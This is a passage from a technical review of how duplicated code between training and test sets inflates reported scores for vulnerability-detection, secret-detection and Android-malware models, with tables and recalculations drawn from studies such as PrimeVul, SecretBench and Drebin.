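Deduplication also changed nothing in Szolnoki and Antal's Java benchmark. Its split with near-duplicates removed at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8 is currently equivalent to the random split. This is surprising, since the benchmark pairs vulnerable methods with their fixed versions, and many such pairs should be near-duplicates. The clone detection may therefore be missing copies, and Szolnoki and Antal call for stronger detection across projects. Splitting by project, by contrast, lowered F1 from 0.446 to 0.298 for the detector UniXcoder and from 0.422 to zero for CodeBERT.

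Copies had a far larger effect on models that repair vulnerabilities. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, retested four such models on a dataset that combines Big-Vul with CVEfixes, a similar collection. The two collections overlap, so many functions occur twice. After removing repeats within each set, they found that 796 of the 1,615 test examples (49%) still had an exact copy in the training set. They then removed these copies from either the training set or the test set and retrained the models. The scores are the share of repairs that exactly match the programmer's fix, averaged over six training runs.

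| Model | With copies | Copies removed from test set | Copies removed from training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 9.1% | 4.8% |

If VulRepair did equally well on new functions before and after retraining, it had correctly repaired about two-thirds of the copied ones. Unlike Big-Vul, this dataset has no large class of safe functions whose copies leave the score unchanged. Memorization also helps more with repair, because a model that has seen a function's fix can reproduce it word for word.

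Removing the copies from the training set gave the lowest scores and reduced the set from 5,183 to 4,387 examples. Yadav and Wilson attribute the difference in scores between the two tests without copies to the loss of training data, but those tests also used different functions. UniXcoder narrowly led with copies included, but VulRepair was clearly ahead in both tests without them.

Some duplicates had gone undetected because each example begins with a tag for the type of flaw, and the same code sometimes has different tags in the two source collections. Ignoring the tags raised the number of duplicates found between the training and test sets from 796 to 923. Removing the additional duplicates from the test set lowered VulRepair's score further, from 13.2% to 10.3%.

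## PrimeVul: MD5 hashing, whitespace and a fall in F1 with several causes

Differences in spaces and line breaks can hide copies, as the flaw tags did in the repair dataset. DiverseVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from security fixes, was deduplicated by comparing MD5 hashes. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) still found exact copies in DiverseVul's training and test sets after ignoring formatting. The paper introduces PrimeVul, a dataset without such copies. A detector trained on Big-Vul had an F1 of 68.26 (out of 100) on Big-Vul and 3.09 on PrimeVul, but exact copies can explain only a small part of that fall.

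### Copies with different spacing

*DiverseVul* (2023) describes a dataset of 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 others, taken from 7,514 commits. Its creators found these commits through two websites that list security issues, according to *Evaluating LLaMA 3.2 for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025). They hashed each function without normalising its formatting, so copies with different indentation stayed in the dataset.

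Ding and colleagues normalised the formatting in four datasets and compared every vulnerable function in the test set with all functions in the training set.

| Dataset | Deduplicated by its creators | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| CVEfixes | No | 18.9% |
| Big-Vul | No | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | Yes, by MD5 without normalisation | 3.3% |
| Devign (as CodeXGLUE) | No | 0.6% |

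Devign's figure is far below the 8–10% from the previous section because that range includes near-duplicates and safe functions.

The count includes training copies with the opposite label, which would mislead a model that had memorized them. Ding and colleagues found such copies in Big-Vul, where the same text was labeled vulnerable in one entry and safe in another. These can't make up much of the 12.7%, since Croft and colleagues found conflicting labels for only about 0.1% of Big-Vul's functions.

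### How PrimeVul removes copies

PrimeVul merges Big-Vul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and CrossVul, another dataset built from security fixes. Ding and colleagues left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security.

For each function in a fixing commit, PrimeVul's program strips spaces, tabs and line breaks from the versions before and after the commit and computes the MD5 hash of each. If the hashes are equal, the commit changed only the layout, and the program drops the function. It then pools the remaining functions from all four sources and keeps one per hash. After choosing which functions to label vulnerable, it hashes those again and removes any remaining repeats. The finished dataset has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects.

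Dropping unchanged functions can remove more data than dropping repeats. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* describes a similar clean-up of seven datasets with 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Only 7.5% of the pairs repeated another pair, but the clean-up also removed pairs whose two versions were identical and pairs whose vulnerable version matched the fixed version in another pair, leaving 100,745 pairs.

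Indentation has no meaning in C, unlike in Python, but stripping line breaks can still merge code that does different things, because `//` starts a comment that runs to the end of the line:

```c
x = 0; // reset
y = 1;
```

```c
x = 0; // reset y = 1;
```

Both become `x=0;//resety=1;`, although only the first sets `y`. Such accidents are probably rare in real code.

The bigger problem is that hashing misses near-duplicates. Renaming one variable or editing a comment changes the hash, since the program strips only formatting characters. Ouchebara and Dupont note that PrimeVul's training and test data still share near-duplicates, though they don't say how many. When they built VulSpot, they also began by removing duplicates with MD5 hashes that ignore whitespace. Of the 283,361 C and C++ functions that remained, 46,708 had a near-duplicate, including many vulnerable functions whose near-duplicate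 was their own fixed version.

Researchers had used stricter matching years before PrimeVul. *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (2018) describes a pipeline that removed a function if either its token sequence or a set of features from its compiled form matched another function's. About 10.8% of the functions remained. *SAGE* (2026) applied a fuzzy filter to PrimeVul, deleting training functions with a similarity of 0.75 or more to any test function.

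### What the three F1 scores mean

Ding and colleagues tested StarCoder2, a code-writing model with seven billion parameters that they had trained further to detect vulnerabilities. They report its accuracy as well as its F1, which is enough to work out how many flaws it found. The share of wrong answers, e, is one minus the accuracy and covers all false positives and false negatives. F1 is therefore 2TP / (2TP + e), with TP as a share of the test set, and

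TP = F1 × e / (2 × (1 − F1)).

PrimeVul's test set has 25,911 functions, of which 695 are vulnerable. The model trained on Big-Vul was 97.09% accurate on this set, which means it made 754 errors. Combined with its F1 of 0.0309, this implies that it found 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions. The model trained on PrimeVul found 85.

The table gives recall and the share of functions flagged, calculated in the same way. For Big-Vul, the calculation assumes that 5.8% of the test functions are vulnerable, as in the whole dataset. The last column is recall when the model may flag at most 0.5% of the safe functions.

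| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Recall | Functions flagged | Recall at 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26 | 71% | 6.2% | 30.9% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05 | 12% | 1.0% | 10.4% |

The model trained on Big-Vul flagged almost nothing in PrimeVul. Choosing a new threshold for each test, as in the last column, raises recall only to 3.2%, so an unsuitable threshold probably doesn't fully explain the result. Four other models showed the same pattern. Their F1 scores were 63 to 67 on Big-Vul, 2 to 6 when the same models were tested on PrimeVul, and 20 to 21 after training on PrimeVul.

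PrimeVul differs from Big-Vul in its amount of copied code, its labels, its split by date and its share of vulnerable functions. Ding and colleagues changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much each one contributed to the fall in F1.

### An upper limit for exact copies

Suppose a detector catches every vulnerable test function that has an exact copy in training. If those functions are a share d of all vulnerable test functions and overall recall is r, then recall on the rest is

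(r − d) / (1 − d).

With d at 12.7%, a detector that finds every copied function and has an overall recall of 0.60 has a recall of 0.54 on functions without a copy. This is the lowest possible value, because a detector that missed some copied functions would have to find more of the others to reach 0.60 overall.

Removing the copied vulnerable functions from the Big-Vul test set would lower StarCoder2's recall from 0.71 to 0.66 and its F1 from 68.3 to about 63.8. Exact copies of vulnerable functions therefore inflated its Big-Vul F1 by at most 4.5 points. Its F1 on PrimeVul after retraining was much lower, at 18.05.

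Copies could matter more when few false alarms are allowed. If the model is most confident about functions it has seen before, copies could make up a large part of the 30.9% of vulnerable functions that it finds at that setting. In the worst case, it finds only 20.8% of the vulnerable functions that aren't copies. Copies could then explain about half of the gap between 30.9% and the 10.4% that it finds on PrimeVul.

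The true effect is probably much smaller, since removing near-duplicates as well as exact copies barely changed LineVul's scores on Big-Vul. The 12.7% figure makes it less likely that the scores held steady because nearly all of Big-Vul's copies are safe functions. More likely, LineVul found copied vulnerable functions hardly more often than new ones.

### The share of vulnerable functions

F1 falls when vulnerable functions become rarer, even if the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. In Big-Vul, 5.8% of functions are vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set. StarCoder2 flagged about 2.2% of the safe functions in Big-Vul and had a recall of 71%. If both rates stayed the same on a test set with PrimeVul's share of vulnerable functions, its precision would drop from 66% to 47% and its F1 from 68 to about 56.

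In this calculation, the share of vulnerable functions accounts for about 12 points of F1, more than exact copies account for in the worst case. Applying both changes gives an F1 of about 54, far above 18.05.

Ding and colleagues tried to rule out class imbalance by training UniXcoder with a heavier penalty for errors on vulnerable functions. Its F1 rose from 21.43 to 24.49 in one setting, but it still missed around 90% of vulnerable functions when its false alarm rate was limited to 0.5%. This suggests that imbalance in the training data was not the main problem. The heavier penalty doesn't remove the effect of imbalance in the test set on precision. Recall at a fixed false alarm rate avoids that effect, and it also fell steeply.

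### Wrong labels

If a fixing commit changes five functions, Big-Vul labels all five as vulnerable, even if four of them only needed small adjustments to match the fix. PrimeVul labels a changed function as vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, or if the public record of the vulnerability names the function or its file. Naming the file counts only if the commit changed no other function in that file.

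Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions selected by each rule and judged 86% and 92% of them to be vulnerable. For Big-Vul, they cite an earlier check that found 25%. If that figure holds for the test set, at least 46 of every 71 functions that StarCoder2 flagged there in agreement with their labels were not vulnerable. It could still predict those labels because the same faulty rule produced the training and test labels. It may have learned what functions in security commits tend to look like.

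Zhang and Chen tested the effect of labels more directly. They corrected labels in Big-Vul by running the old programs and trying to trigger each flaw, then scored five detectors again without retraining them. F1 fell by 4 to 27 points. Their corrected data also leaves out undecided cases, so wrong labels may not account for the whole fall. Even so, the range suggests that wrong labels can affect F1 far more than exact copies do.

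Correcting the labels also reduces the share of vulnerable functions, because many functions labelled vulnerable turn out to be safe. The effects of the corrected labels and the smaller share of vulnerable functions therefore overlap, and adding them would count part of the fall in F1 twice.

### Newer code and other flaws

PrimeVul puts the oldest 80% of its data in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set, and uses the rest for validation. It also keeps functions from the same commit in the same set, because one commit may fix the same flaw in several functions.

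*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) splits PrimeVul more strictly, by repository, and keeps only one function from each commit. PrimeVul's own split can put an older function from a project in the training set and a newer one from the same project in the test set.

Splitting by date also gives the training and test sets different mixes of vulnerability types. According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), a study of automatic repair, writes beyond the end of a buffer make up less than 7% of PrimeVul's training examples but more than 16% of its test examples. Faulty handling of exceptional conditions rises from under 4% to over 10%. A detector may therefore do worse on the test set because it was trained on too few examples of the types that became more common later.

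In Szolnoki and Antal's Java benchmark, CodeBERT detected none of the vulnerable methods, whether the data was split by date or by project. Ding and colleagues don't report StarCoder2's score on a random split of PrimeVul. That score would separate the effect of the date split from that of better labels.

### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

Stricter deduplication can remove useful examples, because a vulnerable function and its fixed version are usually near-duplicates. Suppose a 150-token function is fixed by adding the eight-token check `if (len > 64) return;`. If no shingle repeats, the two versions share 142 of 158 distinct 5-token shingles, a similarity of 0.90. A fuzzy filter with a threshold of 0.8 would treat them as duplicates and keep only one. Keeping the fixed version would remove the flaw from the dataset, while keeping the vulnerable version would remove the safe function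 that is hardest to tell apart from it.

MD5 avoids this problem because the added check changes the hash, so PrimeVul keeps both versions. Researchers can still use fuzzy matching if they apply it only between the training and test sets, as *SAGE* does, or merge only functions with the same label. Ouchebara and Dupont give near-duplicates a shared group number instead of deleting them. In their split by date, they exclude a function from the test set if its group occurs in an earlier set, but a new function and its fix can both stay in the test set.

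Ding and colleagues use such pairs as a separate test. They collected 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text, 564 of them in the test set. A model passes a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. It fails if it flags both, clears both, or gets them the wrong way round. A model that recognises the shared text and gives both versions the same answer therefore fails.

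StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, classified both versions correctly in 2.3% of the pairs and labeled both as not vulnerable in 88.3%. GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, classified both correctly in 12.9%. Random guessing did so in 22.7% in the same test, and Ding and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did no better than chance.

That comparison is unfair to GPT-4. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) show in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* that a program that flags every function with the same probability p passes a share p(1 − p) of the pairs and reverses the same share. Flipping a coin, without reading the code, passes 25% and reverses 25%. The difference between the two rates is a better measure because it is zero for such a program whatever p is. GPT-4 reversed 8.3% of the pairs, so its difference was 4.6 percentage points, which is weak but above chance.

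Length can mislead a detector on these pairs. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that vulnerable functions make up 0.27% of the shortest fifth of PrimeVul's training functions and 9.38% of the longest fifth. A detector can therefore do better by treating longer functions as more likely to be vulnerable. But in 81% of the training pairs the fix makes the function longer, so relying on length makes the fixed version look more likely to be vulnerable than the original.

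Bian and colleagues tested this on 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer. Four detectors rated the vulnerable version as riskier in only 12% to 28% of these pairs. After the researchers made the vulnerable versions longer by adding unrelated comments, the detectors rated them as riskier in 59% to 91% of pairs, although the comments did not change what the code did. Removing copies from the training set would not correct this error.

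### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores of StarCoder2 and GPT-4 are now mainly of historical interest, but PrimeVul is still in use. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on vulnerability detection with data from PrimeVul. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy at 69.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 67.3%, and o3-mini scored 50.5%. Accuracy depends on the mix of vulnerable and safe functions in the test, and a program that flags nothing would score 97% on PrimeVul's full test set.

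Specialised training has also improved results. In *Learning to Focus*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on the lines most likely to matter instead of whole functions, and report an average relative F1 gain of 164%. A relative gain this large is easier to achieve when starting scores are low.

Pairs remained hard for general-purpose models in 2026. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models the same 200 PrimeVul pairs. Grok 4.3 passed 18%, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 9% and GPT-5.2 passed 8%. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, passed 17%. But on a larger set of pairs, it reversed 11%, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across six sets of pairs, a model's F1 depended mostly on how often it flagged both versions and hardly at all on how many pairs it passed.

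The best published result on PrimeVul's pairs is much higher. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that passed 64% of 435 pairs. The system first writes a description of how the code should behave, then checks the code against it.

These tests usually give a model only one function. Ding and colleagues point out that even a person often can't tell whether a function is vulnerable without knowing what calls it and whether other code has already checked its input. A low score on PrimeVul is therefore weak evidence of how well an AI system finds flaws when it can read a whole project and run it.

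Zhang and Chen gave agents that kind of access. The agents rebuilt old versions of programs and wrote inputs to trigger the suspected flaws. They confirmed 20,510 of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul by running the code. In a blind review of a random sample, two people agreed with at least 90% of the confirmations. The agents had the fix to guide them, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown flaw.

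AI systems can also find flaws without that help. Zhang and Chen cite the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which autonomous systems searched 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. In 2024, Google reported 26 previously unknown vulnerabilities found with test programs that AI had written.

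## SecretBench: removing exact copies, then near-copies

Many programs need a password or access key to use a database or paid online service. Developers sometimes write these secrets directly into the code, where anyone who can read it can take them. GitGuardian, which scans public code for secrets, reports that it sent developers 2.5 million email alerts in 2025, 47% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

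In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari measured how copied code affects the scores of models that detect secrets. All four models scored lower without the copies, but the worst model's score fell more than three times as much as the best model's.

### Secrets and placeholders

Most secret scanners search for text that fits a known pattern, such as the prefix `xoxb` of some access tokens for the chat service Slack. Others look for strings that seem random. Both methods raise many false alarms, because code is full of strings that look like secrets but aren't:

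```python
db_password = "k7Qz-t2Vp-88xw"
db_password = "MY_PASSWORD"
```

The upper line may contain a real password, while the lower one contains a placeholder for the user to replace. A trained model can use the surrounding code to tell such cases apart. OpenAI (2026) tests whether its Privacy Filter model finds credentials in code without flagging placeholders.

SecretBench (Basak, Neil and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset for training and testing such models. To build it, the researchers searched GitHub with 761 patterns, excluded forks and inactive projects, and chose 818 repositories that cover many types of secret. They ran two scanners on them, TruffleHog and Gitleaks, and got 97,479 candidate secrets. Two of the researchers then inspected every candidate and judged 15,084 to be real.

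Only 27,336 of the candidate strings are distinct. The scanners search old commits as well as current files, so the same string can appear in the dataset many times, much as functions did in D2A. Excluding forks doesn't prevent this, because the repeats can come from a single project's history.

### Comparing the code around each secret

Soltaniani and Ghafari compared the 200 characters on either side of each secret, leaving out the secret itself. Two versions of the same code therefore count as exact duplicates even if the password has changed, but copies of one password in unrelated code do not.

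They used Allamanis's matching rule, with its original thresholds, to find near-duplicates. They counted copies in the whole dataset and in the subset they later used for training, which covers seven object-oriented languages.

| | All of SecretBench | Seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 97,479 | 23,352 |
| Exact duplicates | 67,523 (69.3%) | 13,779 (59.0%) |
| Near-duplicates | 8,472 (8.7%) | 2,201 (9.4%) |
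| Unique | 21,484 (22.0%) | 7,372 (31.6%) |
| Distinct contexts among the exact duplicates | 6,837 | 653 |
| Contexts left with one per exact group | 36,793 | 10,226 |

The 69.3% figure counts every member of each group. Leaving out one member per group, as in the 2017 GitHub count, gives 62% surplus copies. A duplicated context occurs about ten times on average in the whole dataset and 21 times in the subset.

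Keeping one context per group of exact copies reduces the number of real secrets in the subset from 3,134 to 1,542, so about half of them are surplus copies. Because many of the copies are real secrets, a secret detector can gain a lot from memorizing them.

Unlike Croft and colleagues, Soltaniani and Ghafari count two contexts as duplicates even if their labels differ. Suppose a developer replaces `MY_PASSWORD` with a real password. The surrounding code stays the same, so the two entries have identical contexts but opposite labels. Keeping only one entry per group of duplicates then discards one of the labels. Soltaniani and Ghafari don't report how often this happens.

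### Four models under three conditions

The experiment used only the seven-language subset because training on the whole dataset would have taken too much computation. For each condition, Soltaniani and Ghafari prepared five splits, each with a different test set, and averaged the results.

| Condition | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| All copies | Contexts of every kind, with all copies | Contexts of every kind, with all copies |
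| Exact copies removed | One context per exact group, near-duplicates, unique contexts | The same kinds of context |
| Unique test items | All exact and near-duplicates, plus the remaining unique contexts | Unique contexts only |

With random splits and all copies included, at least 57% of test items would have an exact copy in the training set. Once the surplus exact copies are removed, near-duplicates make up 22% of the remaining contexts.

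Two of the four models use GraphCodeBERT, a language model pretrained on 2.3 million functions. In one, training adjusts the whole network. In the other, GraphCodeBERT stays frozen and turns each context into 768 numbers, which a small network learns to classify. The third is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one token at a time, and it is not pretrained. The fourth is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

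| Model | MCC, all copies | MCC, exact copies removed | MCC, unique test items | Recall, all copies → unique test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.92 |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.93 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 → 0.56 |

GraphCodeBERT is best and the random forest worst in every condition, but the gap between them grows from 0.08 to 0.15 and then 0.25. The LSTM and the frozen GraphCodeBERT are statistically indistinguishable throughout. The copies don't change which model is best, but they could still mislead someone choosing between models. With the copies included, the random forest misses 14% of real secrets and looks like a reasonable alternative that needs less compute, but on unique items it misses 44%.

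The paper concludes that duplicates can raise MCC by up to 26%. That figure describes the random forest's drop from 0.89 with duplicates to 0.65 on unique items, a 27% decrease. Relative to the lower score, duplicates raised its MCC by 37%.

### Changes to the training set

Testing on unique items changes the training set as well as the test set, so the last drop in each row doesn't measure the effect of near-duplicates alone. With exact copies removed, about 8,200 contexts are available for training and validation in each split. If each split in the unique-item condition holds out a fifth of the unique contexts, that number rises to about 21,900. Nearly two-thirds of these are copies of 653 contexts, so only about 8,800 are distinct, slightly more than before.

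The random forest's drop from 0.77 to 0.65 could therefore have several causes. Its test set no longer contains known near-duplicates, but its training data was also far more repetitive, which may have made the model worse on new contexts. The unique contexts may also be harder to classify.

Removing the exact copies also changes both sets. It cuts the number of contexts available for training and validation from about 18,700 to 8,200, and a model may do worse simply because it has fewer examples. *To See is Not to Master* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to use private code libraries, shows how to check for this. It compares removing the training examples most similar to the test with removing examples at random. The share of problems solved at the first attempt differed by at most 0.18 percentage points, so similar examples had contributed little. Soltaniani and Ghafari report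 no such comparison.

The overall drop, from all copies to unique test items, is easier to interpret than the drop at either step. Both conditions keep the copies in training sets that can include about 5,900 unique contexts, so the main difference is in the test sets. Allamanis recommends a similar comparison, but he used the same trained model for both tests. Soltaniani and Ghafari could do the same by taking the models trained with all copies and rescoring them on only the unique contexts in their test sets. Doing this for the models trained without exact copies would help isolate the effect of near-duplicates.

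### Near-duplicates that count as unique

Some of the unique contexts probably have near-duplicates in the training set. The paper defines a unique context as one with no exact copy or near-duplicate anywhere in the dataset. But according to the paper's description, the program searched for near-duplicates only among contexts that had no exact copy, and didn't compare them with the 653 contexts kept to represent the groups of exact copies.

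Suppose a context occurs unchanged in nine commits, and then a developer renames a nearby variable. The nine old copies form an exact group. The new version is a near-duplicate of all nine, but the program never compares it with them. The program counts it as unique unless it resembles some other context that has no exact copy. If the new version is put in the test set, the model will have trained on all nine old copies.

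Croft and colleagues lowered the program's minimum of 20 identifiers, but Soltaniani and Ghafari don't mention doing so. If they kept it, near-duplicates with fewer than 20 identifiers would count as unique too.

The scores on unique items may therefore still be too high. The paper doesn't give enough information to estimate by how much, but rerunning the search with the 653 representatives included would show how many test items are affected.

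### Why GraphCodeBERT lost least

GraphCodeBERT's small drop seems to conflict with evidence from Allamanis and others that larger models memorize more. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes this pattern across several studies.

Those results mostly compare different sizes of similar models, whereas the four secret detectors work in different ways. A random forest can memorize much of its training data without being a large neural network, because its trees can keep splitting the data until each branch contains only a few examples. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of model size. GraphCodeBERT is also small by current standards, with about 125 million parameters.

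The size effect is less consistent when models train further on a small dataset, as GraphCodeBERT did here. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) trained three sizes of the code model StarCoder2 further on Java files, then gave them the start of a passage and tested whether they could continue it exactly. This training raised the success rate for passages that occurred more than three times by 37 points in the smallest model and 31 in the largest, but the largest model gained more on passages that occurred two or three times.

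Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) found a similar ordering to SecretBench's in a study of bug reports. In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, they trained models to predict how serious a bug is, then compared the models' accuracy on 159 test reports that also appeared in the training data with their accuracy on the other test reports.

| Model | Reports also in training | Other reports | Difference in points |
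|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 87% | 44% | 43 |
| Random forest | 86% | 46% | 40 |
| CodeBERT | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 56% | 52% | 4 |

Each model was tested on both groups after the same training, so a change in training data can't explain these differences. But the repeated reports include an unusually large share of trivial bugs, and each accuracy on the 159 reports is uncertain by up to about eight points. Kanatov and colleagues also warn against concluding that Llama 3 resists memorization, since its training may have been too light for it to learn individual reports.

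Pretraining may help explain why GraphCodeBERT lost so little. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained the language model BERT to recognize names in text after deliberately mislabeling some of the examples. BERT learned the general patterns early, and its score then stayed level for several passes through the data before it began to memorize the wrong labels. The same network without pretraining had no plateau. If GraphCodeBERT behaves similarly, its training may have ended before it memorized much. But the frozen version had the same pretraining and lost twice as much MCC, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

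A simpler explanation is that GraphCodeBERT had less to gain from copies. Memorizing an answer raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. GraphCodeBERT scores 0.90 on unique items, so memorizing copies could add at most 0.10. The random forest scores 0.65, so it could gain up to 0.35. GraphCodeBERT may have memorized just as many contexts as the random forest without this showing in its score.

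The models look much more alike when measured by how far they fall short of a perfect MCC of 1. This shortfall roughly tripled for all four, growing from 0.03 to 0.10 for GraphCodeBERT and from 0.11 to 0.35 for the random forest. GraphCodeBERT is clearly the best detector of the four on unique items, but its small drop is weak evidence that it memorizes less.

GraphCodeBERT's 0.90 may also partly reflect help from training examples that the search for copies couldn't detect. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that the more capable a language model is, the more similarly its training responds to a document and a reworded version of it. If this applies to GraphCodeBERT, the model could benefit from training contexts that share meaning but little text with a test item. It may also have seen some of the same public repositories during pretraining.

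### Other scores on SecretBench

Higher scores on SecretBench may also be partly due to copies. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) trained the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on part of the dataset. It reached an F1 of 0.985 on 3,000 test items, half of them real secrets. They selected the data at random and do not describe removing duplicates.

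Their models take the candidate string and the code around it as input, so a repeated string can help even if the surrounding code differs. Basak and colleagues found only 4,014 distinct strings among the 15,084 real secrets. If a random split put 80% of the real secrets in the training set, at least 73% of those in the test set would have an identical string in training.

GPT-4o, which Rahman and colleagues didn't train on SecretBench, reached 0.94 with a few examples in the prompt. Llama's lead of about 0.05 may therefore come partly from repeated secrets. Testing both models only on strings absent from Llama's training set would show how much of that lead remains.

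## Android malware: the same program in training and test sets

File hashing can miss a copy of Android malware even when the only changes are outside the code. An Android app is a single file, called an APK, which bundles the compiled code with images, a list of requested permissions and the developer's signature. Giving a malicious app a new name, icon or signing key produces an APK with a new SHA-256 hash but leaves most or all of the compiled code the same. People who distribute malware routinely make such changes, which security researchers call repackaging. Repackaging helps malware get past scanners that look up the hashes of known files, and it leaves research datasets with many copies that have different hashes.

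### What repackaging leaves unchanged

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*, looked for copies in four malware datasets. Such datasets rarely contain the same APK twice, so the researchers compared the APKs' DEX files, which hold the compiled code, as well as the sequence of basic instructions in that code and the sequence of calls to Android's own functions.

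In Drebin, a widely used dataset of 5,560 malicious apps, 40% of the apps shared their DEX file with another app. One group of 128 apps had the same DEX file and package name (the identifier Android uses for an app) but 128 different APK hashes. In another dataset, only 2.6% of apps shared a DEX file, yet in all four datasets at least 30% shared an instruction sequence. Within Mecor, a malware family (a group of programs derived from one code base), 0.3% of the apps in one dataset shared a DEX file, but 98% shared an instruction sequence.

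Some researchers keep one app per package name instead. Tegegn and Rubin do this in *The Illusion of Success* (2026) to remove old versions of the same app. The rule would reduce the group of 128 to one app, but it misses copies with different package names. Zhao and colleagues found three such apps, which had identical instructions and were apparently posing as different games.

### Leakage in the detector's input

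Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, compare what the detector receives instead of the files. Many detectors turn an app into a feature vector, a list of numbers with, for example, a 1 for each permission the app requests and a 0 for each one it doesn't. A test app counts as leaked if some training app has an identical vector. Other detectors turn the graph of an app's function calls into a vector of decimal numbers, which rarely match exactly. For these, an app counts as leaked if its vector u and a training app's vector v have a cosine similarity close to 1:

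cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

This definition covers repackaged apps as long as the attacker's changes don't affect the features. It also covers some apps that nobody copied, since two simple apps can request the same permissions by chance. The detector can't distinguish copied apps from these chance matches. Liu and colleagues also found benign and malicious apps with identical vectors, which cause unavoidable errors, as the conflicting labels in D2A did.

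They scored detectors with and without the leaked apps in two case studies. In one, the detectors' ranking stayed the same. In the other, a graph neural network overtook a random forest in seven of eight test windows once the leaked apps were removed, so a researcher who had left them in would have recommended the wrong method.

### Why an earlier study found almost no effect

Zhao and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2021. They trained a detector to separate malicious from benign apps, once on a dataset without duplicates and once on an equally large random sample that included them. They averaged the scores over ten splits. These are the results for Drebin:

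| Duplicates defined by | F1 without duplicates | F1 with duplicates | Repeated feature vectors, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX file | 95.7 | 96.8 | 27% → 57% |
| Instruction sequence | 95.4 | 96.2 | 16% → 47% |
| Calls to Android functions | 95.0 | 96.1 | 12% → 44% |

No score changed by more than about 1.3 points, and the paper contrasts this with the much larger effects in Allamanis's experiments. But the last column shows that the sets without duplicates still contained many repeated feature vectors, so by Liu and colleagues' definition, the experiment compared a dataset with some leakage to one with more. The sample with duplicates also contained fewer distinct apps, which may have offset part of the benefit of the copies. F1 was already near 96, which left little room for copies to raise it. In the DEX row, they closed about a quarter of the gap to 100.

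Copies had a larger effect when Zhao and colleagues sorted malware into families without labels. On one dataset, agreement with the true families was 93% without duplicates and 73% with them. But duplicates improved agreement on Drebin, so the direction of the effect depends on the data.

*Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) removed apps with similar features as well as identical ones, and most detectors then scored lower. The filtering removed almost half of the malware but far fewer benign apps. This made malware a smaller share of the data, which can lower F1 by itself, as in PrimeVul.

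### Call graphs and a changed ranking

Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Graphs*, tested eight methods that predict an app's type, such as adware or benign, mostly from its function calls. They treated two apps as duplicates if their call graphs matched on six measurements, including the numbers of functions and calls. About 40% of the apps were duplicates in each of the two datasets, MalNet-Tiny (here 5,000 graphs) and CICMalDroid. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type. The first three methods are graph neural networks.

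| Method | MalNet-Tiny, with → without duplicates | CICMalDroid, with → without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 89.7 → 80.3 | 92.5 → 77.3 |
| GCN | 82.8 → 73.0 | 91.0 → 77.7 |
| GraphSAGE | 76.8 → 65.5 | 78.4 → 63.9 |
| Random forest, all features | 89.6 → 83.9 | 92.5 → 82.5 |
| Random forest, app features only | 78.7 → 70.6 | 89.7 → 78.1 |

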